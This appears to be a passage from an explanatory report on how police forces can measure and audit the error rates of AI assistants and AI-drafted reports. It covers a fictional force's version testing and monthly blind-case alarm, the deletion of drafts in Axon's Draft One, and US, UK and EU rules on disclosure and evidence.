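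The error rate can also change while the model stays the same. The supplier may rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, or the force may connect it to a larger store of records, where a search for Martin Hale finds four men instead of two. Detectives may also change how they use the assistant. Some learn to ask clearer questions, which lowers its error rate. Others get used to correct answers and stop opening the cited pages, so they miss more of its errors.

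### Testing each new version

Northmere's contract requires the supplier to keep the version fixed and to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the instructions or the search. Before accepting a change, the force runs its private set of 500 questions on the new version and compares the answers with those from the old version.

Northmere compares the old and new versions question by question because a better average can hide new mistakes. When the assistant's errors fell from 60 to 50 in the example used earlier, 45 of the 50 were old errors and five were on questions the previous version had answered correctly. If one of the five is a missed alibi, Northmere may delay the update or warn its detectives about that kind of question. It cannot delay forever, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. It may also have to install an urgent security fix first and run the test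 later the same day.

Every run sends the private questions to the supplier's computers again, so the force replaces some of them each year.

### An alarm for the months between

A test at each update will miss changes that nobody announces, so Northmere also runs 30 blind cases every month. Writing 30 fictional cases would take 90 working days, so it writes four and uses real questions from closed cases for the other 26. Its reviewers have already worked out the answers to those questions. Only the four fictional cases test the detective as well as the assistant. The force scores one question from each of 30 different files, so a single difficult file cannot set off the alarm.

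The results statement put the upper limit for material errors at 1.9 percent, and Northmere decides that it can accept a rate of 2 percent. It sounds the alarm in any month with three or more material errors. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of exactly k errors in 30 cases is:

C(30, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 30. At a true rate of 2 percent, the chance of no errors is 54.5 percent, of one error 33.4 percent and of two errors 9.9 percent. The chance of three or more errors, which would trigger a false alarm, is therefore about 2 percent. If the true rate has risen to 10 percent, the chances of zero, one and two errors are 4.2, 14.1 and 22.8 percent, so the alarm sounds in about 59 percent of months.

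| Alarm sounds at | Months with an alarm, true rate 2% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | Average wait at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more errors | 12% | 45% | 82% | 1.2 months |
| 3 or more errors | 2% | 19% | 59% | 1.7 months |
| 4 or more errors | 0.3% | 6% | 35% | 2.8 months |

If the alarm were set at two errors, Northmere would investigate a false alarm about every eight months, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. Setting it at three would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, but the force would wait longer to learn of a real problem. Its detectives ask about 1,700 questions a month, so in 1.7 months at the higher rate they would receive about 280 answers with a material error, compared with fewer than 60 at the usual rate.

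The rule is slow to detect smaller increases. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, the alarm takes more than five months to sound on average. Using more cases each month would shorten the wait. With 100 cases a month and an alarm at six errors, false alarms would be slightly rarer, and the alarm would sound in 94 percent of months if the true error rate were 10 percent and in 38 percent of months if it were 5 percent.

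An alarm can sound even when the assistant has not become worse. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent in one month out of 20 and 2 percent in the rest. In 1,000 months, the alarm would sound in about 29 of the 50 bad months and 21 of the 950 normal ones, so roughly two alarms in five would be false. When the alarm sounds, Northmere warns its detectives, asks the supplier what has changed and reruns the 500 questions, which takes a day.

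### Who should run the tests

The supplier can test most easily, because it has full access to the system, and it can find errors before release. It may also hold information that its customers lack. In 2024, police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to identify which of their reports came from Axon's Draft One. According to EFF, an Axon representative then told them that the company tracked this internally, and the representative exported the list. But a supplier wants to sell its product, and it can choose the cases, the definition of an error and the denominator that make the product look best.

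A police force knows its own files and staff, and it is the only body that can hide a test in its daily work. But it has a conflict of interest, since a bad result embarrasses whoever bought the product. The staff time needed is a greater obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists says the United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, about three quarters of which have fewer than 25 officers. If each agency spent 90 working days writing test files, as Northmere did, together they would spend 1.6 million days, mostly on testing the same few products.

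The federation's memo on AI-written police reports proposes a national programme to avoid this. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, would pay universities to develop a way of measuring how accurate and complete the reports are. Justice Department staff would then test every new product and every major update, and send the results to all the agencies. The programme would be modelled on NIST's testing of facial recognition software. The memo argues that even the largest forces, such as the New York City Police Department, have little incentive to pay for research that thousands of others would use.

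This is the best available answer to the cost problem, but it has two gaps. Somebody has to decide which updates are major, and a change to the standing instructions might seem minor to a supplier but still alter the error rate. A national test also cannot measure how carefully the officers in one town check their drafts. The memo describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which experienced officers who corrected prewritten reports missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. According to the memo, these officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, so results might be better in a department that provides it.

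An independent laboratory has less reason than the supplier to make the product look good, unless the supplier pays for the test and can switch to another laboratory. The laboratory also needs access to the product. The Stanford-led team that tested legal research tools could include Westlaw's assistant only after gaining access to it. A regulator could make access a condition of sale, but its test might take months, and the next update would make the results obsolete.

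The work is therefore best divided. A national body can test each product, while larger forces run their own blind cases and have a university hold the answer key. A department with 20 officers can realistically add to the national result by regularly checking a few random reports against the footage. Boulder's police tried a monthly audit of that kind, according to the memo. Oklahoma City's police compared AI-generated reports with ones officers had written, which is weaker evidence because the officers' reports may contain errors too.

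### The records an audit needs

Northmere keeps four records for everything its assistant produces.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The source recording, or the case file as it stood at the time | What really was said or written |
| The first draft or answer | What the assistant got wrong before anyone edited it |
| The edits, with names and times | Which errors the officer caught, missed or added |
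| The version and settings | Which system made the error, and which other cases it may have affected |

Draft One lacked two of these when EFF examined it in 2025, using Axon's manuals and public records from police departments. It did not store its first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. The activity logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed a statement that they had reviewed it, but not what Draft One or the officer had written.

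In Northmere's trial of drafting software, an auditor with the footage and the 500 finished reports would find ten reports with a material error. Without the first drafts, nobody could tell that eight of these errors came from the software and two from officers, or that officers had removed another 12. Generating the draft again would not help much, because the new text might differ from the one the officer saw.

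Axon did not dispute that it deletes drafts. Its product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared the draft to the unsaved versions of a report that an officer types in a word processor. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas with Draft One a company's software writes the first version and an officer finishes it.

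EFF's argument is stronger, at least for measurement. An officer's earlier wording shows how one person's account developed, but the software's first draft is the only direct evidence of how often the software is wrong. Axon's concern about disclosure is still legitimate. In England and Wales, as Calder and colleagues noted, the defence can use an invented detail in a draft even if the officer removed it. That is a poor reason to destroy the evidence of how many details the software invents, though it does give a force a reason to prefer software that invents fewer.

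### Disclosure laws in Utah and California

Two American states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, and EFF describes both in its review of the year. Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer on any report written with generative AI's help, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy.

Under California's stricter SB 524, a police report must name each AI program used and disclose prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. Whoever prepared the report must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage or audio went into it, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. Under another provision, a draft does not count as the officer's own statement (CalMatters). This partly answers Axon's worry, since a lawyer cannot treat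 the software's mistake as the officer's earlier statement. The California Legislature lists the state's association of public defenders as the bill's source, and according to its analysis, amendments narrowed the audit requirements before the final vote.

While the legislature was considering the bill, EFF argued that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. A California police force that uses Draft One therefore needs a version that saves the first draft, or another way to save it.

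Neither law requires anyone to measure an error rate. California's preserves most of what a researcher would need to calculate one, although the name of a program does not identify the version that wrote the draft. Even a bare disclaimer lets an auditor find the reports and take a random sample. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require a disclaimer, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, searched for its disclaimer and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

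### What courts and regulators require

None of the rules below requires a police force to measure how often its assistant is wrong in daily use.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on error rates |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 | In force, amended in 2023 | Judges may consider an error rate but need not insist on one |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | Not adopted | A low error rate could help to prove reliability |
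| Utah SB 180 and California SB 524 | Passed in 2025 | No measurement |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code, England and Wales | In force since 2023 | Validation of methods the code covers, but no error rate from daily use |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Suppliers declare accuracy; police need not measure it in the field |

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 requires whoever offers expert testimony to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not reliable. Many courts had been leaving that question to the jury, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those rules. The rule applies when an expert relies on AI, but the committee is less sure that it applies when no expert testifies, for example when a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents a facial recognition result.

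Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standard to AI output offered without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters thought it too early for a rule. Others, including the ACLU, said parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

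In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, and the accompanying note gives validation tests that indicate a low error rate as an example. The note also tells judges to consider three matters that a good measurement programme would cover:

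- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- what records the system keeps and what it deletes
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it and have access to it

A product that deletes its first drafts would do badly on the second of these. But the proposed rule may never become law. Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that it could not take effect for more than three years. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360 reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

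Even if adopted, Rule 707 would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. It would probably not cover a summary of a case file, or anything an assistant does in cases that end in a guilty plea.

Under the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code for England and Wales, laboratories and police units must show that a method is fit for its purpose before they use it for an activity the code covers. This validation can include measuring errors, but an error rate measured before deployment does not show how often the method fails in daily casework. Many uses of AI assistants probably fall outside the code. For example, West Midlands Police were doing intelligence work, not forensic science, when a Copilot search produced a football match that never happened.

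The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a measured error rate. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and keep collecting data on its performance after sale. Police forces that use the system have to monitor how it operates and keep its logs. But a supplier could meet the accuracy requirement with its own laboratory tests, and the Act does not require police to run blind cases or re-examine a random sample of answers.

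These duties were due to apply to law enforcement from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Not every AI system used in law enforcement counts as high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. The Act's list includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. A tool that compares witness statements and rates their credibility might qualify, while one that only transcribes them might not.

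### Publishing the results

Northmere publishes its results voluntarily. It issues a new statement for every version of the assistant and leaves the old statements online, because a case from March may reach court after the assistant has changed twice. It also publishes each month's count of errors in blind cases, including months with a false alarm, but keeps the questions secret so that it can reuse them.

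If a rerun confirms that the error rate has risen, the force tells prosecutors as well as the public. It uses the version records to list every answer the faulty version gave. Reviewers first check the answers that detectives relied on for an arrest, a search or a charge, and prosecutors decide what to disclose to the defence.

A force that publishes its error rates may look worse than a neighbour that has measured nothing, and defence lawyers will quote its figures. This could discourage other forces from testing. A national programme would reduce this problem by publishing results for every product it tested, whether or not a particular force wanted them.

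Police and suppliers can also lose out when error rates aren't published. In King County, Washington, prosecutors found that an AI-assisted report mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They refused to accept any police narrative written with AI, though they said in their memo that they hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future. A supplier with independently measured error rates could show prosecutors evidence of how reliable its reports are.
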